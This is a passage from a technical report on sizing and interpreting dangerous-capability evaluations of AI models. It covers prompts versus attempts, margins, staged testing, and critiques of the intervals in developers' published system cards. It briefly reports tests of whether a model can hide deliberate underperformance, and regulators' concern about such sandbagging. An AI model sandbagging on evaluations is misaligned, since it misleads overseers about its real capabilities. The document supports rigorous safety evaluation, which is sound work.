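A rough value for the intraclass correlation, ρ, reduces the required number of prompts further. The bracket σ_b² + σ_w²/m equals s(1 − s) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m), so evaluators can calculate it using a ρ from a similar test. For a score of 40%, a 5-point margin and 10 attempts per prompt, the required number is 476 at the lowest ρ that Zhou and colleagues found on programming problems (0.59), 578 at the median (0.74) and 720 at the highest (0.95), all far above 100.

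The most direct method is to run a pilot with the planned model and tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises evaluators to size the test from a pilot and then add a margin, because the pilot's estimate is uncertain. A pilot of 30 prompts from the running example's population, with 10 attempts each, would estimate the variance of the shares with a standard error of about 14%. Adding 15% to 25% more prompts is a reasonable allowance for this uncertainty, but the total need not exceed the worst-case number of 785.

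Miller suggests estimating the variances from earlier evaluations with many attempts per question. When questions come in groups and evaluators use only a subsample, Miller recommends drawing whole groups, because a few questions from each would not show how similar questions within a group are.

### Choosing the margin from the costs of the two errors

A margin of 5 points means that evaluators want a good chance of clearing a model whose true score is 5 points below the threshold, and accept that results for models closer to the threshold will often be undecided. If undecided results lead to restrictions, the margin should be the distance below the threshold at which needless restrictions become unacceptable. Restricting a model 1 point below the threshold probably does little harm, since a slightly better successor would need the same safeguards anyway, but restricting a model 20 points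 below would achieve very little.

The harm from the opposite error, clearing a dangerous model, should determine z_α. Kaur weighs the two errors using a ratio L, the harm from releasing a dangerous model divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay. Release has the lower expected harm when the odds that the model is dangerous, given the results, are at most 1/L. If the odds were even before the test and L is 100, the results must lower them by a factor of at least 100 to justify release.

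We can apply this rule to the power formula to find how much worse a missed capability must be than an unnecessary restriction for the conventional settings to be right. Suppose the true score is either T or T − δ. An observed score exactly at the cutoff lies z_α standard errors below T and z_β standard errors above T − δ. By the formula for the bell curve, such a score is exp(−(z_α² − z_β²)/2) times as likely if the true score is T as if it is T − δ. With z_α = 1.96 and z_β = 0.84, this ratio is 0.21, so a score that barely passes shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of only 4.8. With even prior odds, the usual combination of a two-sided 95% interval and 80% power is therefore right if a missed capability is about five times as bad as an unnecessary restriction.

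Few people would put the ratio that low for help with biological weapons. For L = 100 and even odds, z_α should be 3.15, which reduces the chance of clearing a model at the threshold from 2.5% to 0.08%. With a 5-point margin and 80% power, the evaluation would then need 1,071 prompts, about twice as many as before. This result depends on L and the prior odds, which nobody knows precisely, but the calculation does show that evaluators can't justify a 95% interval by convention alone.

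The margin δ is different from the safety margin in policy documents, which moves the threshold T that evaluators compare the score against. Shah and colleagues explain that developers need a safety margin because they cannot run evaluations constantly. Developers set the pass condition below the real capability threshold to make sure that a model does not cross that threshold between tests. If a model might gain 5 points before the next test and danger starts at 45%, the evaluators should set T at 40%.

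A safety buffer does not reduce the number of prompts needed. If T is 40%, a model with a true score of 40% will almost never have its entire interval below T. Evaluators who have already lowered T to allow for sampling error count that error twice if they also require the entire interval to lie below T. It is clearer to use the buffer for future gains and weak elicitation, and the interval for sampling error.

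Very small margins are seldom worthwhile. A 2-point margin requires 3,297 prompts, and that precision is wasted if experts can't agree whether the danger begins at 40% or 50%. Gekker and colleagues recommend tests that measure performance both at the critical level and within some margin of it, which also lets developers see when a model is approaching the threshold.

### When the threshold is itself an estimate

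Evaluators often set T by measuring how well human experts do on the same kind of task. The experts' average is then an estimate with its own standard error. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is

√(SE² + SE_T²),

where SE_T is the standard error of the threshold. Suppose the 45% in the running example were an expert average with a standard error of 3 points. The gap of 5 points would have a standard error of √(4.1² + 3²) = 5.1 points, and the half-width of its interval would be 10.0 instead of 8.0.

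Extra prompts for the model do nothing to reduce SE_T. To keep the same power, evaluators need

n = (z_α + z_β)²(σ_b² + σ_w²/m) / (δ² − (z_α + z_β)² SE_T²).

For a 5-point margin, 80% power and 10 attempts per prompt, the requirement rises quickly:

| Standard error of the threshold, in points | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 528 |
| 0.5 | 573 |
| 1.0 | 769 |
| 1.5 | 1,797 |
| 1.8 or more | no number is enough |

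A standard error below 1.8 points is hard to achieve for a human baseline. If individual experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over 20 experts has a standard error of 3.4 points. Even with unlimited prompts, the smallest margin detectable with 80% power would be 9.4 points, and detecting a 5-point margin would take more than 70 experts. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that existing methods for measuring human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to assess differences between people and models reliably. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, also asks for baselines to be "statistically robust" in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

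Evaluators can recover some precision by giving the experts and the model the same prompts, as in a paired comparison of two models. This pairing does not cancel the variation between experts, because another group of experts might have been better or worse.

A developer can also treat the measured expert average as a fixed policy threshold. If it declares in advance that T is 45%, uncertainty in that average no longer affects whether a model has crossed the threshold. The uncertainty still affects comparisons with experts, so the developer may claim that a model scores below 45%, but not with the same confidence that the model is worse than experts.

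### When the verdict rests on several tests

Developers usually run more than one test for each dangerous capability, and the right way to combine the results depends on the threat. Gekker and colleagues observe that most threats either require several capabilities or have several routes to harm. If each test covers a separate route, crossing the threshold on any one test makes the model dangerous, so evaluators must rule out a crossing on every test before they can clear the model. If each test covers a step an attacker needs, the model is dangerous only if it crosses the threshold on all of them, so evaluators can clear it by ruling out a crossing on one test.

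The two rules have very different error rates. The table assumes four tests with independent sampling errors, each with a two-sided 95% interval and 80% power:

| The model is dangerous if it crosses on | To clear the model, evaluators must rule out | Highest chance of clearing a dangerous model | Chance of clearing a model that is a margin below T on every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| any test | all four | 2.5% | 41% |
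| all tests | at least one | 9.6% | 99.8% |

With the "any" rule, a dangerous model is at or above the threshold on at least one test, and it wrongly passes that test at most 2.5% of the time, so the error rate needs no correction. The power does, because a safe model has to pass all four tests, and with 80% power per test it does so with a probability of only 0.8⁴ = 41%. Raising the overall power to 80% requires 94.6% power per test. With a 5-point margin and the running example's variances, that takes 854 prompts per test instead of 528.

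With the "all" rule, a dangerous model gets four chances to pass by luck. Evaluators can correct for this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of tests. Each test then has a 0.625% chance of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold, and z_α rises from 1.96 to 2.50. The overall error stays below 2.5% even if the tests' sampling errors are correlated. A safe model needs to pass only one of the four tests, so 286 prompts per test would be enough for 80% power if the model is 5 points below the threshold on every test.

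The "all" rule therefore requires less testing and is more lenient, which gives a developer a reason to prefer it. Evaluators should choose the rule based on the threat analysis and record their choice before testing. If an attacker could hire a specialist or buy a tool to do one of the supposedly essential steps, the model's failure at that step doesn't make it safe.

Dividing results into many small groups can greatly increase the smallest effect that an evaluation can reliably detect. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, applies Bonferroni corrections to three families of tests. With 3 tests, one for each capability, it could detect effects of 2 to 3 percentage points with 80% power. With 12 tests, one for each combination of capability and environment, it could detect every effect of 10 points or more. With 216 tests, which split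 those 12 combinations across 18 pairs of models, it could not reliably detect effects below 40 points in some cells.

Most of that loss comes from having less data in each group. Going from 3 tests to 216 raises the two-sided critical value from 2.39 to 3.68, which by itself makes the smallest detectable effect only about 1.4 times as large. Evaluators who want a separate verdict for every subject area should therefore apply the power formula to the number of prompts in each area rather than to the total for the whole test.

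### Miller's formula for comparing two models

Miller derives a similar formula for the number of questions needed to tell two models apart. It assumes that both models answer the same questions. With m_A attempts per question for model A and m_B for model B, the number is

n = (z_α + z_β)²(ω² + σ_A²/m_A + σ_B²/m_B)/δ².

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' within-prompt variances, and δ is the difference in score that the evaluation should detect. The new term, ω², is the variance across prompts of the difference between the models' true success rates. It equals the sum of the two models' between-prompt variances minus twice their covariance, so it is small when the same prompts are hard for both models. Miller uses a two-sided test, with z_α = 1.96.

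In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and there is no within-prompt variance. Detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power then takes 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. But the example assumes success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which gives ω² = 1/12 and lowers the requirement to 727 questions. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. The error does not affect the formula, and 1,000 questions is still the right order of magnitude.

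A threshold verdict has the same structure as a comparison between two models, with a fixed number in place of the second model. If a second model in the running example had the same variances as the first, detecting a 5-point difference between them would take 1,055 prompts per model with separate sets of prompts. If both models received the same prompts and their shares of successes had a correlation of 0.5, it would take 528, the same as the threshold verdict. With a correlation of 0.75, it would take 264.

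Repeated attempts also help more in a comparison, because giving both models the same questions cancels much of the between-prompt variance. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the attempts per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. In the running example, with 100 prompts and a fixed threshold, the same increase reduces the smallest margin detectable with 80% power only from 13.7 points to 11.5.

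Evaluators should therefore not reuse a comparison study's number of prompts for a threshold test, or the reverse. Kaur shows that the two can need very different numbers of prompts when the behaviour is rare. At a harm rate of 1%, AdvBench's 520 prompts are more than enough to bound one model's rate, but they give only a 23% chance of detecting that a new model's rate is half that.

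## Dividing a budget between prompts and attempts

The sample-size formula gives the number of prompts needed for any number of attempts per prompt. The cheapest combination depends on the cost of a prompt relative to that of an attempt.

### The cheapest number of attempts

Let c_p be the cost of writing and checking one prompt, and c_g the cost of one attempt, including grading. The whole evaluation then costs n(c_p + mc_g). The best m follows in three steps:

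1. Multiply the variance of the population score by the total cost. The n cancels, leaving (σ_b² + σ_w²/m)(c_p + mc_g). The smaller this product, the more precision each unit of money buys.
2. Multiply out the brackets: σ_b²c_p + σ_w²c_g + mσ_b²c_g + σ_w²c_p/m.
3. Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal.

Setting them equal gives

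m* = √(σ_w²c_p / (σ_b²c_g)).

Suppose a prompt in the running example costs as much as 50 attempts. Then m* = √(0.08 × 50/0.16) = 5. The table gives total costs for a 5-point margin and 80% power, with one attempt as the unit of cost:

| Attempts per prompt | Prompts | Cost per prompt, with its attempts | Total cost | Above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 754 | 51 | 38,454 | 26% |
| 2 | 628 | 52 | 32,656 | 7% |
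| 5 | 553 | 55 | 30,415 | – |
| 10 | 528 | 60 | 31,680 | 4% |
| 20 | 515 | 70 | 36,050 | 19% |

The curve is flat near its minimum because the two terms that depend on m make up only 17% of the product there. Doubling m from the minimum doubles one term and halves the other, which raises their sum by a quarter and the product by 4%. The running example's design, 100 prompts with ten attempts each, costs 6,000 units. The best design for that budget is 109 prompts with five attempts each, which narrows the half-width from 8.0 points to 7.9.

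Because m must be a whole number, a second attempt at each prompt is worthwhile only if adding a prompt uses more of the budget than 2σ_b²/σ_w² attempts, which is 4 attempts in the running example. Zhou and colleagues derive the same formula for m* and put the threshold for their programming problems at about 3.5 attempts. That threshold is for continuous m, and requiring a whole number doubles it to about 7.

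The formula applies to the average success rate. An evaluation that reports pass@12 needs at least 12 attempts per prompt whatever they cost.

### When new prompts are free

If c_p is zero, the product in step 1 only grows with m, so one attempt per prompt is best. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same result by fixing the total number of responses. In the running example, spreading 1,000 attempts over 1,000 different prompts would reduce the half-width from 8.0 points to 3.0, the half-width that the analyst claimed after pooling the attempts.

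Evaluators still need to repeat some prompts to separate σ_b² from σ_w². Zhou and colleagues consider this a better reason to repeat than precision, at least on their problems. A second attempt at a random subset of the prompts would be enough for rough estimates of both.

Some advice to use more attempts is meant for classifying individual prompts rather than estimating an average. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested whether four small models refused 876 harmful requests at several temperatures. For one model, a single response matched the majority label from 20 responses only 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one to ten samples per prompt, depending on the temperature, which makes sense for finding out which requests the model doesn't refuse. For an average over all the prompts, single attempts are noisy but unbiased, and adding prompts reduces the noise faster than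 adding attempts.

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, measured the trade-off on a task where questions already existed. They compared two ways for a model to search the web before answering a question, and spent about 34 million tokens on each of three designs:

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error of the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
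| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

(Each "search" is a full sequence of four queries.) Measured in tokens, the design with the most questions did best, even though this was a comparison between two methods, where repetition is most useful because much of the variation in difficulty cancels. Under the fees that Ning and colleagues recorded, the ranking of the first and last designs was unresolved, because cached text is cheaper to process and the design with 174 questions needed fewer than half as many search requests.

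### What prompts and attempts might cost

Prompts for dangerous-capability testing are rarely free. The prices below are assumptions chosen to show the range, and the variances come from the running example. The price of a biology question covers four hours of expert writing and checking at $100 an hour, and the price of a long agent task covers 40 hours.

| Test | Cost of a prompt | Cost of an attempt | m* | Extra cost of using 5 attempts |
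|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology question, graded by software | $400 | $0.05 | 63 | 8% |
| Biology question, graded by an expert | $400 | $25 | 3 | 4% |
| Long agent task | $4,000 | $100 | 4 or 5 | 0% |
| Long agent task, shared between ten models | $400 | $100 | 1 or 2 | 32% |

The cost of grading answers matters as much as the cost of writing prompts. If an expert has to spend 15 minutes grading each answer, the best number of attempts per biology question falls from 63 to 3. Even where 63 is optimal, making ten attempts instead would cost only 3% to 4% more.

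The last row shows what is probably the most common budgeting mistake. A developer that runs the same tasks on ten successive models should charge each evaluation a tenth of the writing cost, which lowers m* and favours a larger set of tasks. This saving disappears if the tasks leak into training data and someone has to replace them. Once the tasks exist, their cost is sunk, so a team that can't afford to run all of them five times should usually run more of them once or twice instead of running fewer five times.

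Five attempts per prompt seems a reasonable default when prompts are expensive, but it is a poor one when attempts are the main cost.

### A pilot, then the main run

The variances have to come from somewhere, and unless an earlier evaluation supplies them, that means a pilot:

1. Draw about 50 prompts at random from the kind of task under test, and run two or three attempts at each.
2. Estimate σ_w² and σ_b², remembering to subtract the attempt noise from the variance of the shares.
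3. Compute m* from the two costs and round it.
4. Put that m into the sample-size formula to get n.
5. Add prompts to allow for error in the pilot, up to the worst-case number.
6. Run the full set, and compute the final interval from its results rather than from the pilot's variances.

If a pilot of 50 prompts with three attempts each happened to estimate both variances correctly, the running example would get m = 5 and n = 553. A 15% allowance would raise n to 636.

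Errors in the pilot matter much more for n than for m. If the pilot's intraclass correlation is 0.1 too high or too low, evaluators would choose four or six attempts instead of five, which raises the required budget by less than 1%. But the number of prompts is proportional to the estimated variance. With 50 pilot prompts, that estimate has a standard error of about 10%, so the 15% allowance leaves a roughly one in ten chance that the main run is still too small. Even with no allowance, an estimate 13% too low would reduce the power only from 80% to about 74%.

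The limited evidence favors a pilot with many prompts and few attempts at each. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, repetition could reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1.34 for the median model. With all 99 problems, the 95% interval for this factor was typically 0.54 wide after two attempts per problem, 0.39 after three and 0.33 after five, so the third attempt was worthwhile but the next two added little.

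Ning and colleagues' pilot of 96 questions, with two searches per question, predicted the standard errors of their three designs to within 4%. A cruder forecast, √(V/n), where V is the pilot's variance per question and n is the new number of questions, was accurate to within 3.5%. But the estimated split between the sources of variance was unstable. On 48 questions, the share of variance attributed to questions fell from 70% with two searches per question to 32% with five. Ning and colleagues recommend more than two searches per question in the pilot if the main run will use a different number. A pilot with the same number of searches per question (m) as the main run avoids most of this problem, because √(V/n) doesn't require the split.

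When prompts share sources, the number of sources in the pilot limits how well it can estimate the correlation within sources. Qiu advises using several problems from each of at least 15 sources, and cites simulations of medical trials by Eldridge and colleagues (2016) in which pilots were usually too small to estimate the correlation within groups. A team that tests many versions of a model can use each evaluation as the pilot for the next.

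Counting the pilot prompts toward the final score is probably harmless if the pilot is a small part of the total and evaluators used it only to estimate variances. If they also let the pilot's score influence whether to continue, the pilot becomes the first look of a staged test.

### Testing in stages

The ordinary interval isn't valid if evaluators write the second half of an expensive test only when the first half leaves the verdict open. If they look halfway and again at the end, and stop whenever the interval clears T, they have two chances to clear a model by luck. Their risk of wrongly clearing a model whose true score equals T rises from 2.5% to about 4.2%. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports simulations in which the rate of errors in both directions was above 8% with two looks and 11% with four, compared with a nominal 5%. If evaluators keep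 adding prompts and checking without limit, the interval will eventually clear T even when the true score equals T.

This easily happens after an undecided result like the one in the running example. Evaluators who then write another 100 prompts and recompute the usual interval have taken a second look, whether or not they planned to.

Group-sequential designs, which are common in clinical trials, fix the number of looks in advance and widen the interval to compensate. Pocock's method uses the same enlarged multiplier at every look. The O'Brien-Fleming method uses a very large multiplier early on and nearly the ordinary one at the end. The table applies both to the running example, with five attempts per prompt, one look halfway, and 80% power to clear a model with a true score of 40%:

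| Design | Multiplier halfway | Multiplier at the end | Maximum prompts | Average prompts, true score 40% | Average prompts, true score 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single analysis | – | 1.96 | 553 | 553 | 553 |
| Pocock | 2.18 | 2.18 | 614 | 470 | 310 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 2.80 | 1.98 | 558 | 500 | 310 |

O'Brien-Fleming looks like the better choice for most capability tests because it barely raises the maximum sample size. It is also used in medicine, where the protocol in *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* planned three analyses this way and needed 560 patients instead of 546. Earlier work found that the best time for a single early look is about halfway through the data with Pocock and two thirds of the way through with O'Brien-Fleming. *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials* (He, Cro and Billot, 2025) extends that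 work to more looks.

Each stage has to be a random sample of the prompts, because starting with the easy ones will make the early result misleading. Tests that stop early also exaggerate how far the score is from the threshold, as low-powered tests do. With the O'Brien-Fleming design and a true score of 40%, the scores that end the test halfway would average about 36.6%.

A confidence sequence removes the need to plan the looks. It is a series of intervals, one after each new prompt, that all contain the true score at the same time with 95% probability, so evaluators can stop whenever they like. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version. After n prompts, the half-width is

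√(ln(2/δ_n)/(2n)), with δ_n = 6 × 0.05/(π²n²).

Each observation here should be the share of a prompt's attempts that succeed. This freedom makes the interval much wider. After 553 prompts the half-width is 12.3 points, compared with 3.5 for the ordinary interval, and reaching 5 points takes about 4,170 prompts. The formula works well only for models far from the threshold T. For example, a model that scores 20% when T is 45% would be cleared after about 110 prompts. More elaborate constructions give narrower intervals.

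### Staged testing of language models

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's method to stored results from 206 models that process images and text. One of their stopping rules is the threshold rule, which ends the test once the score is reliably above or below a fixed value. In a simulation, they dropped models that fell below 60 points and tested the rest until the half-width reached 2 points. They dropped 86 models early and used 30% of the available examples, compared with 50% without the threshold.

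Arviv and colleagues also tried the common shortcut of a small fixed sample. With 200 examples per dataset, evaluators could separate only 55% of 1,000 pairs of models, compared with 76% for the staged method. They note that their method assumes independent examples, so repeated attempts at a prompt would have to be averaged into one result.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build confidence sequences that use earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions, though choosing at random was sometimes better. They estimate the fixed-set score, which is the average over a fixed bank of questions. A conclusion about that score would apply to the population only if the bank were so large that which questions it contained hardly mattered.

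The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) points out that the savings in all this work come from easy cases. A model whose true score is close to the threshold will use nearly the whole budget under any valid rule.

### When the set cannot grow

Sometimes evaluators can't get more prompts because the few experts who could write them are busy, or because each task takes months to build. More attempts or variants of existing prompts will not make up for having too few prompts to estimate the population score, which leaves three honest options.

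Evaluators can widen the margin (to 11.5 points in the running example), announce it before the test, and accept that the test will pass only clearly weaker models.

Evaluators can report the result as undecided. The survey of sequential methods includes procedures that abstain or escalate a case instead of requiring a decision. For a dangerous capability, escalation might involve a different kind of test or having experts work with the model directly, with safeguards in place until the results arrive.

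Or they can restrict the claim to the fixed set. In the running example, they could then report that the model is below 45% on these 100 prompts.

For a fixed-set claim, more attempts help, particularly at the prompts with mixed results. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes making a few attempts at every prompt to estimate the standard deviation of its outcomes, then dividing the remaining attempts in proportion to those standard deviations. If evaluators already knew the success rates in the running example, they would make all 1,000 attempts at the 32 even-chance prompts and narrow the half-width from 1.75 points to 1.0.

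If a model solves a prompt 5% of the time, it will fail all three first attempts 86% of the time. The prompt's estimated standard deviation is then zero, so it gets no further attempts and counts as 0%. On a test with many such prompts, the score would be too low, and underestimating a capability is the dangerous error. Evaluators can avoid this bias by giving every prompt at least one attempt in the second step and computing the score from that step alone.

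There is a middle option when the population is finite and known. Suppose a company has a list of 150 weaknesses in its own systems and builds tests for 100 of them, chosen at random. The finite-population correction reduces the between-prompt part of the variance to one third of its value (1 − 100/150). The half-width falls from 8.0 points to 4.9, and the resulting interval, 35.1% to 44.9%, narrowly rules out the capability for that list.

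## Published capability reports and what their intervals leave out

Developers and government institutes publish their results with intervals, unlabelled error bars or counts alone. Most of the published uncertainty estimates cover only random variation between attempts on a fixed set of prompts, even when the conclusion is about a wider population of tasks.

### OpenAI's system cards

In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI computes 95% intervals for pass@1 by resampling the attempts at each problem, so the intervals describe uncertainty in the score on that fixed set of problems. OpenAI warns that this method leaves out some of the variation between problems and "can underestimate uncertainty for very small datasets".

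That warning is too mild. The half-width for the population score is √((σ_b² + σ_w²/m)/(σ_w²/m)) times the half-width for the fixed-set score. This factor doesn't depend on n, so in the running example it is √21, or 4.6, whether the test has 20 problems or 20,000. A larger dataset narrows both intervals, but the published one is still too narrow by the same factor for any claim about the population.

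OpenAI repeated the passage almost word for word in its August 2025 card for GPT-5. Both the method and the warning are missing from the introductions to the capability assessments in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), its card for GPT-5.5 the following month, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). None of these introductions describes another method.

The Astra card gives 95% intervals for some other tests. OpenAI ran 50 software tasks and 400 multiple-choice questions three times each to test whether the model could hide deliberate underperformance, and plotted Wilson intervals for the results. OpenAI doesn't specify in the captions whether n in the Wilson formula is the number of tasks or the number of samples. If it is the number of samples and ρ is 2/3, the design effect is 2.33 and the intervals are too narrow for the population score by a factor of 1.5.

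The GPT-5 card also contains results from SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks. SecureBio ran each test ten times and reported the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores. GPT-5's reasoning model scored 41.4 ± 1.7% on a virology test. The 1.7 points are attempt noise, but a reader can use them to estimate ρ:

1. The standard deviation of a single run's score is √(σ_w²/n). With the 322 questions that OpenAI later gave for SecureBio's virology set, σ_w² is 322 × 0.017² = 0.093.
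2. The two variances add up to 0.414 × 0.586 = 0.243, which leaves 0.150 for σ_b².
3. The intraclass correlation is therefore about 0.6, and the half-width for the population score, averaged over ten runs, is 4.4 points.

The estimate is rough, because ten runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. The wider interval doesn't affect the comparison with human experts here, since they averaged about 23%.

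### Anthropic's error bars and its 45 problems

Anthropic has labelled some benchmark charts "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", according to Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Sampling within problems resamples only the attempts, so these bars also describe the fixed-set score. Arawjo points out that the label doesn't specify whether a bar shows one standard error or a confidence interval, or at what level. According to Arawjo, developers who plot error bars mostly plot standard errors, and readers then treat a range with about 68% coverage as nearly certain.

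Together, the two problems make the error bar much too narrow. In the running example, one standard error from resampling attempts is 0.85 points, while the 95% half-width for the population score is 8.0 points. A bar of ±0.85 points would contain the population score only about 16% of the time. Arawjo recommends plotting clearly labelled 95% intervals, which would correct the use of one standard error but not the choice of what to resample.

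One danger threshold depends on Anthropic's set of 45 hard software problems, whereas none seems to depend on those benchmark charts. The threshold was 50%, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 47% over ten attempts. Assuming ρ = 2/3, the 95% interval is 44.0% to 49.3% for the fixed-set score and 34% to 59% for the population score. The model is therefore below the threshold on these 45 problems, but it could be above or below it on software tasks of this kind in general.

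The data would not support the population claim at any value of ρ. Even if every problem had the same success rate, the interval's half-width would be 4.6 points, and the score is only 3.3 points below the threshold. To show with 80% power that a model this close to the 50% threshold is below it, Anthropic would need about 1,230 problems at ρ = 2/3, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

### Ten attempts at one network

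The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated attack against a computer network. It has reported 3 completions in 10 attempts and, later, 6 in 10. These attempts all concern one task, so the binomial formulas apply directly, with a sample size of 10:

| Completions | Wilson interval | Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 10.8% to 60.3% | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| 6 of 10 | 31.3% to 83.2% | 26.2% to 87.8% |

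A rise from 3 completions in 10 attempts to 6 in 10 is weak evidence that the success rate changed at all, though it may have doubled. If the rate had stayed the same, chance would split the nine completions at least this unevenly 37% of the time. Detecting a rise from 30% to 60% with 80% power takes about 42 attempts in each evaluation.

Both intervals describe a fixed set that contains a single prompt. Ten attempts at one network don't measure the success rate on other networks. An analyst also can't estimate how much networks differ, because the variance of the shares, V, has a divisor of n − 1, which is zero here. A thousand attempts would determine the success rate on this network to within about 3 points but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about other networks.

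The counts have no numerical threshold. They could still support a threshold of one completion of this particular network, since three completions prove that the model can do it.

Results from OpenAI's own cyber range give an idea of how much luck affects the result on a single scenario. ChatGPT agent failed all 16 of its first attempts at a simple scenario about gaining higher access rights. When OpenAI later ran 30 attempts, the agent succeeded once. A model with a success rate of 1 in 30 fails 16 times in a row about 58% of the time, so the first result was not surprising.

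By March 2026 the range had 15 scenarios, and OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.4 passed 11 and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. OpenAI calls GPT-5.4's result "a step down", but the totals differ by only one scenario, and a model with a 10% chance of success per trial would fail all 16 trials 19% of the time. If the 15 scenarios are a sample from a larger population, the 95% Wilson interval for GPT-5.4's pass rate runs from 48% to 89%.

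This range is one of three tests that OpenAI uses for its High level in cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 met the requirements of all three, so OpenAI could not rule out the capability and treated the model as High. The imprecision matters less here because OpenAI does not treat the three results as proof of the capability. It would matter more if a model narrowly failed one test and OpenAI used that failure to rule out the capability.

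### 108 questions and 19 scientists

OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA contains 108 questions. Each describes a published laboratory protocol that contains an error, gives the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the human baselines. The median expert scored 42%, and the baseline for what OpenAI called the expert consensus was 54%. All the o3 and o4-mini models that OpenAI tested scored below 54%, and all but one scored below 42%. These scores were part of the evidence for OpenAI's conclusion that the models had not reached the High level in biology.

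Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% if every refusal counts as a success. The first figure equals 134 successes in 324 attempts, which fits three attempts per question. The 95% intervals are then:

| | 41.4%, as graded | 45.4%, refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling attempts only, ρ = 2/3 | 38.8% to 43.9% | 42.8% to 47.9% |
| Questions as a sample, ρ = 2/3 | 33.2% to 49.5% | 37.1% to 53.7% |
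| Questions as a sample, ρ = 1 | 32.1% to 50.6% | 36.0% to 54.8% |

If 54% is a fixed threshold, the score as graded is below it for any value of ρ. For the adjusted score, the verdict changes from "ruled out" to "undecided" once ρ exceeds about 0.77, just above the median of 0.74 that Zhou and colleagues found on programming problems. Neither score is distinguishable from the 42% baseline. An analyst who resampled only attempts would wrongly conclude that the adjusted score was above the median expert for questions of this kind.

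With three attempts at each of 108 questions, the smallest difference the test can detect with 80% power is about 11.8 points. The two baselines are 12 points apart, so the test is just large enough to distinguish them. The test would place a model exactly as good as the median expert below 54% in about 82% of evaluations, but would do so in only 29% for a model with a true score of 48%. Showing with 80% power that a model 5 points below the threshold is in fact below it would take about 610 questions.

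All of this treats 54% as exact. OpenAI now describes this figure as the 80th-percentile expert's score and uses it as an "indicative threshold". With 19 experts and no assumption about the shape of the distribution, a 95% interval for the 80th percentile runs from the eighth-best score to the best. The interval is narrower if we assume that experts' scores follow a bell curve. With a median of 42% and an 80th percentile of 54%, the curve's standard deviation is 14.3 points, and the estimated 80th percentile has a standard error of about 4.7 points.

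That is larger than the standard error of Astra's score, 4.2 points at ρ = 2/3. If the two errors are independent, the interval for the 12.6-point gap between Astra and the 80th percentile has a half-width of 12.3 points, so it narrowly excludes zero. With the adjusted score, the gap is 8.6 points and the half-width is 12.4, so the data don't establish that Astra is worse than an 80th-percentile expert. Adding questions would not help much unless OpenAI also recruited more experts.

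TroubleshootingBench, a related OpenAI test, has a weaker baseline because its 36.4% threshold is the 80th percentile of only 12 experts' scores. The chance that 12 random experts would all score below the true 80th percentile is 7% (0.8^12 = 0.069), so even the best expert's score is not a valid one-sided 95% upper bound on that percentile. The 156 questions also come from only 52 protocols, with three questions each. If the correlation within protocols were 0.24, as in the earlier example of shared sources, the questions would provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. Astra's 48.4% is still clearly above the threshold if 36.4% is treated as exact.

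OpenAI did not use the ProtocolQA result to conclude that Astra was below the High level. Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds for High on the other three biology tests, two of which OpenAI considers possibly saturated. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, recommends statistical analysis and quantifying uncertainty. The companion report AI 800-3, described earlier, explains how to do this.

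Under the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice, evaluations should have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Companies should also draw out a model's abilities well enough to minimise the risk of underestimating them, including when the model deliberately underperforms.

Neither document sets a minimum number of prompts. An interval computed by resampling attempts arguably counts as quantified uncertainty, so a developer could report one and claim to follow the NIST draft. Such an interval is harder to reconcile with external validity, or whether a result holds outside the test. A developer who draws a conclusion about tasks in general should therefore report the population interval, or state that the interval covers only the listed prompts.

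### Errors that more prompts do not reduce

Suppose a model's real ability is exactly at the 45% threshold, but a flaw in the test lowers its expected score to 40%. With the running example's variances and ten attempts per prompt, the evaluation would wrongly clear the model 23% of the time with 100 prompts and 80% of the time with 528, the number that gives 80% power for a 5-point margin. Adding prompts raises the error rate because it narrows the interval around 40% instead of the true 45%.

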